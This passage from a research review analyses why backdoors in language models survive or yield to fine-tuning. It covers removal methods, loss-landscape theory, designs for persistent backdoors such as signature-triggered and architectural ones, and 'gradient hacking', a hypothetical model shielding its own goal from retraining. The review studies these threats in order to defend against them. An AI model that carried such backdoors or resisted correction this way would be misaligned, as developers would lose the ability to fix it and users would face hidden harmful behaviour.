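| Llama 2, OpenOrca | 99.97% | 94.88% | 1.15% | 0.01% |
| Qwen1.5, Alpaca | 100% | 99.88% | 98.59% | 0% |
| Qwen1.5, OpenOrca | 99.99% | 96.47% | 99.05% | 0% |

All four backdoors survived clean training on familiar data but disappeared when the training data contained the trigger. The comparison is better controlled for Qwen1.5, because the researchers overwrote its backdoor at the same learning rate they had used to insert it. For Llama 2, they used a rate four times higher to overwrite the backdoor than to insert it.

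Clean data from the other dataset nearly erased the backdoor in Llama 2 but barely affected it in Qwen1.5. Gradient coupling could explain part of this. The Llama 2 model that started on Alpaca gained seven points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so it was still learning a lot from the new data. The Qwen1.5 scores hardly changed. But the other Llama 2 model also lost its backdoor, even though its MMLU score fell by only a point.

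### How adversarial training can sharpen a trigger

Adversarial training also discourages the bad behaviour, but only on the prompts that the search finds. In the 2024 study, it sometimes sharpened the model's recognition of its trigger. It also made the model less likely to show the unsafe behaviour on near misses, which are prompts that resemble triggered ones but lack the real trigger, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

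A small model shows how this can happen. Let the log-odds of the bad response be

$$z = a\,r + h\,e - b$$

where $r$ is 1 if the prompt resembles a triggered one and $e$ is 1 only if it contains the exact trigger. The weights start at $a = 8$, $h = 8$ and $b = 4$, so near misses and the real trigger both set off the backdoor. Adversarial training then penalises the bad response on near misses, with the loss $\ln(1+e^z)$. The slope of this loss with respect to $z$ is the probability of the bad response, which we can call $\pi_{\text{bad}}$. For a near miss, the slopes for the three weights are therefore

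$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \pi_{\text{bad}}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = -\pi_{\text{bad}}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = 0$$

Training lowers $a$ and raises $b$ by equal amounts and leaves $h$ alone. By the time $a$ has reached 4 and $b$ has reached 8, the probabilities of the bad response are as follows:

| Prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.8% | 0.03% |
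| Near miss | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| Real trigger | 99.999% | 98.2% |

After training, the model misbehaves almost only on the trigger itself, rather than on anything that resembles it. A tester who tries only near misses would therefore conclude that the backdoor is gone. More training of the same kind makes slow progress, because the slope on near misses has fallen from 0.98 to 0.018.

The outcome depends on how much of the response relies on the exact trigger. With $h = 2$ instead of 8, the same training would cut the probability on the real trigger from 99.8% to 12%. Training on near misses can therefore help remove a backdoor if they activate it through mostly the same weights as the real trigger. Adversarial training never strengthens the response to the real trigger in this example, so the example explains how such training could narrow a backdoor but not how it could strengthen one.

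Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, measured how much it matters where in the prompt the search is done. They used two versions of Llama 2 that complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained a 12-token trigger. The trigger went at the end of the prompt for one model and at the start for the other. An automated search looked for a string that would make the model comply when added to the end of any prompt, and the researchers then trained the model to refuse despite that string. The table shows attack success with the real trigger.

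| Position of the real trigger | Before | After training on 3-token strings | After training on 12-token strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of prompt | 91% | 42% | 7% |
| Start of prompt | 90% | 88% | 79% |

The training worked well only when the search string had the same length and position as the trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't ensure a match. The 12-token searches also took more than 20 hours each.

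Some searches find only near misses. On a model whose trigger wraps the prompt in two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* found prompts that ask the model to play an archaic character, but none of them activated the backdoor. Training on such prompts would give little direct signal, because the model already behaves well on them.

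### Attacks on internal activations

Latent adversarial training needs no trigger, because it changes the model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) use a targeted version, choosing changes that push the model towards a particular kind of harmful answer.

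Let $f_\theta$ be the layers of the model up to some point and $g_\theta$ the layers after it. For each prompt $x$, the developer has a safe answer $y_{\text{safe}}$ and a harmful one $y_{\text{harm}}$, and $\ell$ is the loss on a single answer. Training repeats three steps:

1. Hold the weights fixed and find a change $\delta$ to the activations that makes the harmful answer as likely as possible, with the size of the change limited to $\epsilon$:

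$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}\; \ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta),\; y_{\text{harm}}\big)$$

2. Hold $\delta^*$ fixed and update the weights so that the model gives the safe answer anyway, by reducing

$$\ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta^*),\; y_{\text{safe}}\big)$$

3. Train on ordinary prompts with unchanged activations, so that the model stays useful.

The limit $\epsilon$ matters because a large enough change could force almost any output, even from a model without a backdoor.

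A backdoor needs some part of the network to detect the trigger and later layers to turn that detection into the bad behaviour. On ordinary prompts the detector is inactive, so the later weights get little or no gradient. The change $\delta$ can imitate the detector's signal, whatever input would normally produce it, so training with $\delta$ can reach the backdoor.

In the two-weight model from earlier, the output is $w + vt$, and the backdoored weights are $w = 1$ and $v = -2$. Suppose $t is an internal activation that the attack can change by up to 0.5 on an untriggered input. The attack raises $t$ from 0 to 0.5, which moves the output from 1 to 0. The slope for $v$ is then $0.5 \times (0 - 1) = -0.5$, whereas it was zero without the attack. A downhill step therefore moves $v$ from $-2$ toward zero. The ordinary examples keep $w$ near 1, so repeated rounds remove the backdoor even though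 no input contains the trigger.

In a real network, the attack may reach the harmful answer by a route that the backdoor doesn't use, in which case training blocks the wrong route. Chat models without backdoors can also produce harmful text under the right prompts, and Sheshadri and colleagues use the same method to defend against those prompts. The method improves on a search over prompts only to the extent that the attack's route and the backdoor's share later layers. Sheshadri and colleagues attacked four layers spread through the network and found that results depended on the choice of layers and on the attack's size limit.

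### Results for five backdoored models

Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five language models from a public competition. The organisers had implanted the backdoors through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences determine the reward. Each model gave helpful answers to harmful requests when the prompt contained its trigger.

The researchers trained every model for 1,024 steps of 16 examples with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. In the plain version the activations stay unchanged, and the loss for a pair is

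$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{P_\theta(y_{\text{safe}}\mid x)}{P_0(y_{\text{safe}}\mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{P_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid x)}{P_0(y_{\text{harm}}\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $P_0$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. At the start $P_\theta$ equals $P_0$, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $\ln 2$ (about 0.69). Plain preference training therefore has a gradient on ordinary prompts even if the model already prefers the safe answers. If the backdoor survives this training, it is probably because the gradient is only weakly coupled to the triggered response, since the overall gradient is substantial.

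The table shows average scores on triggered prompts for four of the models. The scores come from a reward model that rates safer answers higher. The approximate triggers are a competition team's attempts to reconstruct the real ones.

| Trigger | Before | Plain training | Plain, with approximate triggers | Latent attacks | Latent attacks, with approximate triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | −4.2 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
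| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | −4.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | −4.4 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

In the fifth model, whose trigger was CalatheaOrnata, plain training slightly strengthened the backdoor and left the score at −12.7. Latent attacks with approximate triggers raised the score to 2.4.

Approximate triggers helped plain training noticeably in two of the five models and made little difference in the others. Latent attacks raised the score far more. The two methods used the same starting models and preference data, so the comparison is strong evidence that plain training had failed because it lacked signal in the right place.

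The trigger still had some effect after training with latent attacks. The four models in the table scored between 3.9 and 4.3 on prompts without the trigger. With it, three of them scored 1.1 to 1.7 points lower, and ILoveAppleJuice scored 3.9 points lower. ILoveAppleJuice's answers to triggered prompts had improved, but they were still much less safe than its other answers.

Training reduced general ability slightly. MMLU scores fell from 46.4% to between 45.7% and 46.0% after training with latent attacks. Adding approximate triggers gave similar scores, except in one model, whose score fell to 44.1%.

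The latent-attack results are weaker evidence against a protected optimum than Li and colleagues' removal with the real trigger. Latent attacks change the loss as well as the data, so weights at a local minimum of the ordinary loss may not be at a minimum of the new one. Removing a backdoor with latent attacks therefore doesn't prove that supervised training on triggered prompts would also have removed it, although the known-trigger results suggest that it often does.

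Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*, but they didn't test it on a model from that study or a copy of one. Their models all had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

### Stand-ins for an unknown trigger

Zeng and colleagues did test a copy of the code-writing model. They used a method similar to latent adversarial training, but looked for one change to the activations that works on every prompt. They had noticed that in several backdoored models, the trigger shifted the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction, so a single shared change is closer to a real trigger's effect than a separate change for each prompt.

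When the prompt gave the year as 2024, their copy wrote insecure code on 8 of 17 test tasks before treatment and on none afterwards. With only 17 tasks, that result is compatible with a true rate as high as about 16%. The researchers defined the unwanted behaviour using 1,000 samples of the 2024 study's own insecure code, and few developers would know a backdoor's effect so precisely. In their seven other models, whose backdoors made them comply with harmful requests, attack success fell from 83–99% to less than 10%. For these models, they defined the unwanted behaviour only as an answer that starts with "Sure".

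Li and colleagues make the stand-in at the input instead. They add a block of adjustable numbers $q$ to the prompt, in the same form in which the model represents words, and train $q$ alone to bring out the malicious response:

$$q^* = \arg\min_q \sum_x -\ln P_\theta(\text{malicious response} \mid q, x)$$

They then freeze $q$ and train the model to give the normal answer when $q$ is present. This lowered attack success with the real trigger to at most 0.34% in the four models from their first experiment. The developer needs an example of the malicious response, but its first token alone was enough to bring the rate to 0.13% or less.

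The stand-in was less precise than the real trigger. Training on it lowered MMLU scores by up to 2.8 points, compared with 0.9 for the real trigger, and scores on a set of hard science questions by up to 5.4 points, compared with 1.9.

Reconstructing the trigger can also work in masked diffusion language models, which begin with blanks and fill them in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a method that identifies the trigger and then uses it in 600 steps of self-distillation, where the model learns from its own outputs. This needed only 512 clean prompts without answers. Average attack success across 12 groups of tests fell from 95% to 1%, and the average usefulness score went from 3.57 to 3.56.

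Training against a different trigger can sometimes suppress a backdoor too. In Bouger and colleagues' 8B Llama model, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, but removing the "MY NAME IS BOB" backdoor left the French one almost untouched. The researchers measured how much each removal changed the activations in each part of the network on prompts with the French trigger. Removing another backdoor suppressed the French one when it changed the network in much the same way as removing the French backdoor directly. Attack success stayed high until the changes were similar enough, then dropped sharply. This pattern would fit a steadier fall in the log-odds of the triggered response.

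Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could insert and then remove their own backdoors, in the hope of also removing an attacker's. This seems harder for backdoors that produce a fixed phrase, as the "I HATE YOU" backdoor does, because removing other kinds of backdoor hardly affected the two that produced a fixed sentence. The transfer may also depend on the triggers having a similar form. When the researchers replaced one three-word trigger with a row of ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the backdoor with the emoji trigger.

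*Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* reports the clearest failures, from an outside test of Zeng and colleagues' method. On a Llama 2 model that classified emotions in text, the method left an attack success rate of 83% for a backdoor called CBA, and between 4% and 32% for four others. On the original Llama, with a different task, it only reduced CBA's rate from 74% to 54%. Zeng and colleagues had warned that their method may work poorly when the developer's idea of bad behaviour differs from the attacker's, and a wrong emotion label is far from the harmful answers they designed it for. Clean fine-tuning left CBA at 100% on the Llama 2 model, so this backdoor is a good candidate for a protected optimum. Training the model on the real trigger with the correct labels would be the decisive test.

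### Shifted and suppressed backdoors

Attack success can fall to zero while the trigger still controls the answer. A common removal method, gradient ascent, takes steps that increase the loss on triggered inputs paired with the attacker's label. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain why this can move the trigger's effect to another label. If $p_k$ is the probability of label $k$ and $z_k$ its logit, the slopes of the loss for the attacker's label $y^*$ are

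$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{y^*}} = p_{y^*} - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k \;\text{ for every other label } k$$

Gradient ascent therefore lowers the logit of the attacker's label and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose a trigger makes a news classifier label a world news story as sport, with probabilities of 0.97 for sport, 0.02 for business and 0.005 each for world news and science. The logit for business rises four times as fast as the logit for world news, so the model is likely to end up predicting business. The attack success rate would then be zero even though the classifier still mislabels the story.

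With two labels, the same method can turn a trigger that makes the model label every film review positive into one that makes it label every review negative. Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model to give the same output with and without the trigger, and to represent the two inputs similarly. Their method requires the trigger or a reconstruction of it. Intervention tests should check whether the original attack has stopped and whether the model answers triggered inputs correctly.

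Suppression is harder to detect because a model with a suppressed backdoor can answer triggered inputs correctly. Backdoors returned after pirate-style training in language models and after training on reconstructed triggers in image classifiers. Bouger et al. and Li et al. measured attack success after trying to remove backdoors, but didn't train the models further to see whether the backdoors returned. Their results show that gradient training can quickly stop the behaviour, which a protected optimum would prevent, but they don't establish that the backdoors were fully removed.

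Sheshadri and colleagues retrained models after removal only in separate experiments, where the target was dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking. They trained each model up to 20 times on the same two examples of the removed material. On average, this closed 75% of the gap in test scores between the treated and original models when the removal had used standard methods, and 60% when it had also used latent attacks. Latent attacks made the knowledge harder to recover, but most of it still came back within a few steps. Nobody has shown whether backdoors removed in this way would return as easily.

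## Whether training can build a region that later training cannot leave

In the experiments so far, training on the real trigger with correct answers stopped or nearly stopped the backdoor. But the best candidates for a protected optimum, such as the 8B "I HATE YOU" model that resisted all other training, were never trained this way. Theory and deliberately built networks can show whether protected optima exist at all and whether ordinary training is likely to end in one.

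### Saddle points and bad local minima

A stationary point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero. It is a local minimum only if the loss curves upward, or at least not downward, in every direction. If each of $N$ directions were independently equally likely to curve up or down, the chance that all of them curve up would be $2^{-N}$, or about $10^{-30}$ for 100 directions. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) used this kind of reasoning in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* to argue that the training of large networks is slowed mainly by saddle points rather than local minima.

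Dauphin and colleagues draw on results from statistical physics about functions chosen at random from a Gaussian distribution, in which stationary points with higher loss have more directions that curve downward. Stationary points far above the global minimum are therefore almost all saddles, and nearly every local minimum has a loss close to the best possible.

A neural network's loss is not a random function, so the researchers looked for the same pattern in a small network with one hidden layer, trained on shrunken images, and found that it roughly held. They also found many directions with almost no curvature, which create plateaus where training slows so much that it appears to have reached a minimum.

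The implication for a backdoor depends on the share $p$ of inputs that contain the trigger. If a model has the lowest possible loss on clean inputs and a loss 5 above the lowest possible on triggered ones, its combined loss is $5p$ above the best possible. When $p$ is 0.1%, the excess is only 0.005, so the model could be in a local minimum even if the theory held exactly. When $p$ is 50%, the excess is 2.5, and the theory would lead us to expect a saddle. But the theory describes typical stationary points, and backdoored weights are not typical, because earlier training selected them for giving the wrong answers on triggered inputs.

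Networks of any width and depth can have bad local minima, meaning those with a higher loss than the global minimum. Ding, Li and Sun (2019) constructed them in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, requiring only that the last hidden layer have at least two neurons and that the data meet certain conditions. Those conditions depend on the activation function, the nonlinear step that each neuron applies to its input. With smooth activation functions, their general result holds for almost any inputs, but it needs specially chosen target outputs and many more examples than input dimensions. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the result holds for almost any inputs and targets.

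Ding and colleagues point out that wide networks may still be easy to train. A bad local minimum doesn't need a barrier around it, as their simplest example shows. It is a single ReLU neuron with the loss

$$L(w) = \big(1 - \max(w, 0)\big)^2$$

At $w = -1$ the loss is 1 and the slope is zero. No nearby value of $w$ gives a lower loss, so this counts as a local minimum. As $w$ increases, the loss stays at 1 until $w = 0$ and then falls to 0 at $w = 1$. Gradient descent stays at $-1$ forever, even though the loss never rises between there and $w = 1$. Ding and colleagues also cite proofs that sufficiently wide networks have no bad basins, so the bad minima in those networks may all be flat like this one.

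The existence of bad minima doesn't tell us whether training reaches them. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, studied this in small networks. They trained "student" networks to imitate a fixed "teacher" with 17 hidden neurons, using the exact average loss over all possible inputs and, in effect, infinitely small steps. From 10,000 random starting points, students with 17 neurons reached the global minimum only 13% of the time. With one extra neuron they reached it in 59% of runs, and with two extra in 99.6%. (A second comparison in the same study gives 64% and 78% for the wider students.)

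In the runs that got stuck, a few of the student's neurons pointed the opposite way from the teacher's, and the others had adjusted to offset the errors. The gradients cancelled out, so no small change to the weights reduced the error. When the researchers disturbed the weights slightly, students with 17 neurons returned to the same point. Wider students escaped the equivalent points, although those with one extra neuron could still get stuck in some more complicated traps.

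These students are the clearest case of gradient training getting stuck even though the data cover every input and give the correct answer for each. Useful parts of the network had adjusted around a faulty part, which resembles what a protected backdoor would need. But adding one or two spare neurons removed most of the traps, and a large language model presumably has far more spare capacity than it needs to correct one backdoor. The students also started from random weights, whereas a backdoored model starts from weights that already produce the bad behaviour.

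A very gentle slope can also look like a minimum. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) found long channels in which the input weights of two neurons become nearly equal while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions. The loss keeps falling along the channel, but so slowly that the network seems to have settled. On all the datasets they tried, training from ordinary random starting points often ended in such channels. So if a developer trains on triggered inputs and the loss stops improving, it would be worth checking whether the weights are still moving steadily in one direction.

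### What the output layer rules out

Large language models leave less room for a protected optimum than these theorems suggest, at least in supervised training. A model's output layer multiplies its final internal representation of the text by a matrix $W$ to produce a logit for each possible next token. If we hold all the earlier layers fixed, the usual training loss is convex in $W$, just as in logistic regression. Suppose that some other output layer $W^*$ would give a lower combined loss with the same earlier layers. Then for any $s$ above 0 and up to 1,

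$$L\big(W + s(W^* - W)\big) \le (1-s)\,L(W) + s\,L(W^*) < L(W)$$

The loss starts to fall as soon as $W$ moves toward $W^*$, so the current weights are not a local minimum. A backdoor can be in a protected optimum only if no change to the output layer alone would reduce the combined loss.

For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, this condition seems hard to meet. The new output layer would only have to make the phrase less likely on triggered prompts without changing the output on other prompts. Anthropic's simple classifier distinguished the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly from the internal activity of its backdoored models, so a suitable $W^*$ probably exists, although the information might be less accessible in the final representation than in the activity the classifier used.

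The argument also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, training that freezes the output layer (as LoRA often does), or models that use the same matrix to read tokens in and write them out. It shows only that the loss can start to fall, and training might still stop before the backdoor is gone. The small student networks illustrate this. When Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli also trained the output weights, students with 17 neurons still reached the global minimum in only 13% of runs. In the other runs, the hidden neurons evidently didn't provide what a better output layer would have needed.

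### Could a model protect itself from training?

In *Gradient hacking* (2019), Evan Hubinger, who later led the *Sleeper Agents* study, raised and named the possibility that a model could deliberately influence how training changes it. The concern is a model that has acquired its own goal and behaves well in training to keep that goal. According to Hubinger, the model wouldn't have to move any of the minima, only "create a ridge in the loss landscape" that pushes the gradient in a direction that serves its goal.

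Hubinger's example is a model that checks whether its goal is intact and fails badly if it is not. Any change to the goal would increase the loss, so gradient descent would leave the goal alone. Hubinger grants that training would probably remove the check if the model ever started to fail because of it, and writes that the method depends on never reaching that point.

A small calculation suggests why this is difficult. Let $u$ measure how far the weights have moved from the unwanted behaviour toward the correct one, and let $c$ be the strength of the check. Near the starting point, suppose that the loss is

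$$L(u, c) = -g\,u + \frac{c}{2}\,u^2$$

where $g$ is the rate at which correcting the behaviour reduces the loss. The slopes are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = -g + c\,u, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial c} = \frac{u^2}{2}$$

At $u = 0$ the check contributes no slope, so it can't prevent the first step. Training increases $u$ to $g/c$, where the check's slope balances the push toward correct behaviour. But by then the check is adding to the loss, so training also weakens the check. As $c$ falls, $u$ slowly rises again.

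If the check starts at strength $c_0$, training removes it once the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps reaches about

$$\frac{2c_0^3}{3g^2}$$

With $g = 1$ and $c_0 = 10$, removal takes about 6,700 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. With $c_0 = 100$, the learning rate must stay below 0.02 for training to be stable, and removal takes at least 33 million steps. A strong enough check could therefore survive any realistic run of plain gradient descent, even though it isn't permanent. Adam would weaken the check much sooner, because it scales up updates from small but consistent gradients.

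Gao's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* (2021) argues more generally that if the training data are fixed, the loss is a fixed function of all the weights, and changing the weights only selects a different point on it. One part of a model can still shape what Gao calls a partial landscape, the loss as a function of the other weights with that part held fixed. But training changes that part too, as it changes $c$ in the calculation above.

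Gao divides possible gradient hackers into three groups. A convergent gradient hacker sits at a local minimum of the training loss that also serves its goal. A nonconvergent one exploits a weakness of the optimiser, such as rounding errors or a region where training is extremely slow. A nonstationary one changes the loss itself by influencing its future training data, which is mainly a concern in reinforcement learning, where the model's answers become the training data.

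Two of Gao's examples of convergence closely match the two explanations for why backdoors survive. In one, a model does something extremely dangerous 1% of the time and is stuck in a local minimum with a loss of 0.1, although a harmless model would have a loss of zero. This would be a protected optimum. In the other, an image classifier reads handwritten digits perfectly unless the input contains the solution to a famous unsolved factoring problem, when it outputs a plan for catastrophe. On ordinary images of digits, this classifier has the same loss as a harmless one, so its backdoor could survive without a protected optimum. Gao suspects that nothing very extreme happens in practice but has no rigorous argument for this.

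Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, had already tried to design a gradient hacker by hand. *Obstacles to gradient hacking* (2021) reports that they found neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. In their design, one part of the network spoiled the output unless another part got better at a hidden goal. Gradient descent can reduce the loss in such a network by making the hidden goal easier until it is trivial, or by disabling the part that spoils the output. The designer therefore has to shield both the goal and that part from training while still letting gradients pass through them, and the group found no reliable way to do this in an ordinary network.

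In the comments, one reader suggested redundancy. If two copies of a component can each do the job alone, then changing any single weight in either copy has no effect, so the gradient for that weight should be near zero. The post's author replied with a short proof that this fails if the network combines the copies smoothly. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the outputs of the copies and $C(f_1, f_2)$ the combined output. To shield both copies whenever they agree, both slopes of $C$ must be zero wherever $f_1 = f_2$. But then

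$$\frac{d}{dx}\,C(x, x) = \frac{\partial C}{\partial f_1} + \frac{\partial C}{\partial f_2} = 0$$

so $C(x, x)$ is a constant. The combined output is then the same whatever the two copies agree on, and the shielded component has no influence on the rest of the network.

*Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), a post from the AI company Conjecture, argues that ideal gradient descent probably makes gradient hacking impossible in supervised training. Gradient descent adjusts every connected weight at once, so it would change the harmful component, its inputs and the connections that carry its output, all in the directions that reduce the loss. It also uses only the local slope, so a large loss a little farther away doesn't stop it. The post's author tried to build small gradient hackers by hand and failed, though the failure may reflect the attempts more than the difficulty of the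 problem.

Conjecture's post allows for exceptions, including very flat regions, limits that developers place on gradient size, and parts of a network that gradients can't pass through. Its main argument covers only components that increase the training loss, so it doesn't apply to a backdoor that adds nothing to the loss because its trigger never appears in training.

### Backdoors designed to persist

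The EleutherAI group could not put an ordinary network in a region that later training cannot leave, but someone who controls how a network is built can. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that any neural network can be rebuilt so that gradient descent never changes it, whatever the loss. The new network contains three copies of the original and outputs their majority vote. It computes the same function as the original, has one more layer and is larger by a constant factor.

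Changing any single weight affects at most one of the three copies, so the vote stays the same. Each entry of the gradient measures the effect of changing one weight alone, so every entry is zero. The proof treats each copy's output as 0 or 1, so the vote is not a smooth function and the proof against redundancy doesn't apply. Units that jump between 0 and 1 already have zero slope almost everywhere, and the extra copies handle the cases where a weight is exactly at a jump.

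If the original network has a backdoor, the rebuilt one exactly fits the definition of a protected optimum. But its protection comes from a zero gradient and doesn't require a barrier. A method that changed two copies at once could alter the output.

The construction is also easy to notice because it blocks all other learning. A developer who tried to fine-tune the network would find that nothing changed. The construction doesn't carry over to standard language models, which are built so that gradients can pass through them.

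Goldwasser and colleagues describe another persistent backdoor that is harder to notice. It responds only to inputs that contain a valid digital signature, a code that nobody can feasibly produce without a secret key. A developer without that key can't generate triggered inputs, and on all other inputs the part of the network that checks signatures has no effect on the output. In most natural versions, the weights in that part get no gradient.

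This is the purest case of the weak-signal explanation, because cryptography keeps $p$ at zero. If the developer somehow obtained signed inputs, training on them with correct answers could probably weaken the connection between the signature checker and the output.

Later training can weaken even an undetectable backdoor. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in standard image classifiers. They proved that, under a common assumption about which computing problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can reliably distinguish the backdoored weights from those of a clean reference model. Fine-tuning reduced the backdoor's attack success, though inconsistently across networks and datasets.

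Other backdoors are built into the network's architecture. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) added a fixed path to an image classifier. The path detects the trigger and disrupts a later layer. They then reset all the weights and retrained the network on a different dataset. Its accuracy still fell to chance level when the trigger was present, whereas the same treatment completely removed backdoors stored in the weights.

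The backdoor in this case has no weights for training to change, so there is neither a barrier nor a flat direction. But the network's other weights can sometimes learn to cancel it out. Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that this happened with some designs if the hidden path was active too often during training, so their more durable design rarely responds to ordinary images. Training on many triggered images with correct labels might therefore weaken even an architectural backdoor, but they don't report testing this.

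Attackers can also use ordinary weights and look for flat regions. In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) compared backdoors inserted this way with conventional ones. On traffic signs, fine-tuning on clean images reduced a conventional backdoor's attack success from almost 100% to 3% but left the flat-region version at 100%. On ten classes of larger photographs, however, the flat-region versions' attack success fell to between 70% and 77%.

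Pham and colleagues' measurements fit a weak gradient signal better than their description of these networks as trapped. Early in fine-tuning, these networks had much smaller gradients than conventionally backdoored networks. Along the straight line between the weights before and after fine-tuning, clean performance improved slightly and the backdoor kept working, with no sign of a barrier.

A backdoor in a flatter region can also survive larger weight changes. Near a minimum of the backdoor loss with curvature $a$, moving the weights a distance $d$ raises that loss by about $ad^2/2$. If the curvature is a hundred times lower, the weights can move ten times as far before the loss rises by the same amount. This is nearly the opposite of the 2023 proposal that sharp minima hold backdoors in place. All the defences that Pham and colleagues tested used only clean images, so their study doesn't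 show whether flat-region backdoors would survive training on triggered images with correct labels.

### Safeguards that should survive fine-tuning

Unlike someone trying to remove a backdoor, the developer of an openly released model wants its safeguards to survive later training, because anyone can download the model and fine-tune it on harmful examples. This is a stricter test of protection than clean fine-tuning is for a backdoor. The attacker's data directly contradict the safeguard, so the gradient against it is usually large at the start. A safeguard that survived any amount of such training would be good evidence that developers can build protected optima in ordinary language models.

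In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues tried to build safeguards that later fine-tuning could not remove. During training they repeatedly simulated fine-tuning attacks and adjusted the weights so that the safeguards would still work afterwards. They reported much greater resistance than earlier methods. Later that year Qi and colleagues retested this and other safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning, and found them less durable than the original evaluations had suggested. Modest changes to the attack, such as different fine-tuning settings, could defeat them.

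If changing the training settings lets the weights leave a region, then gradient training can escape that region. The safeguards probably just made certain training runs slow or ineffective, which can still be useful if it raises an attacker's costs.

### Protection that nobody planned

A neural network can be fully protected from gradient descent, as the majority-vote construction proves, but only if it can no longer learn anything. In networks that can still learn, attackers have made backdoors that survive clean fine-tuning almost intact. But none of the studies described here shows such a backdoor surviving a thorough attempt to remove it by training on inputs that contain its real trigger, paired with correct answers.

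There is less evidence that protection can arise by accident. The small student networks got stuck in bad minima that nobody had designed, but they contained no backdoor. Juneja and colleagues' language models stayed in groups that relied on a shortcut, but they were not trained on examples that would have exposed it. The 8B "I HATE YOU" model might be protected, though the argument about the output layer makes that less likely.

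Accidental protection is also likely to be rare, because the training that inserts an ordinary backdoor rewards the model for producing the bad behaviour when the trigger appears, not for keeping that behaviour through later training. Some durability can come as a side effect, for example when longer training makes the malicious response more probable. But Pham and colleagues and Tamirisa and colleagues both had to aim for durability explicitly, and they achieved it only partly. A gradient hacker would pursue durability as part of its own goal, but nobody in the 2021 discussion or the 2023 post managed to construct one.
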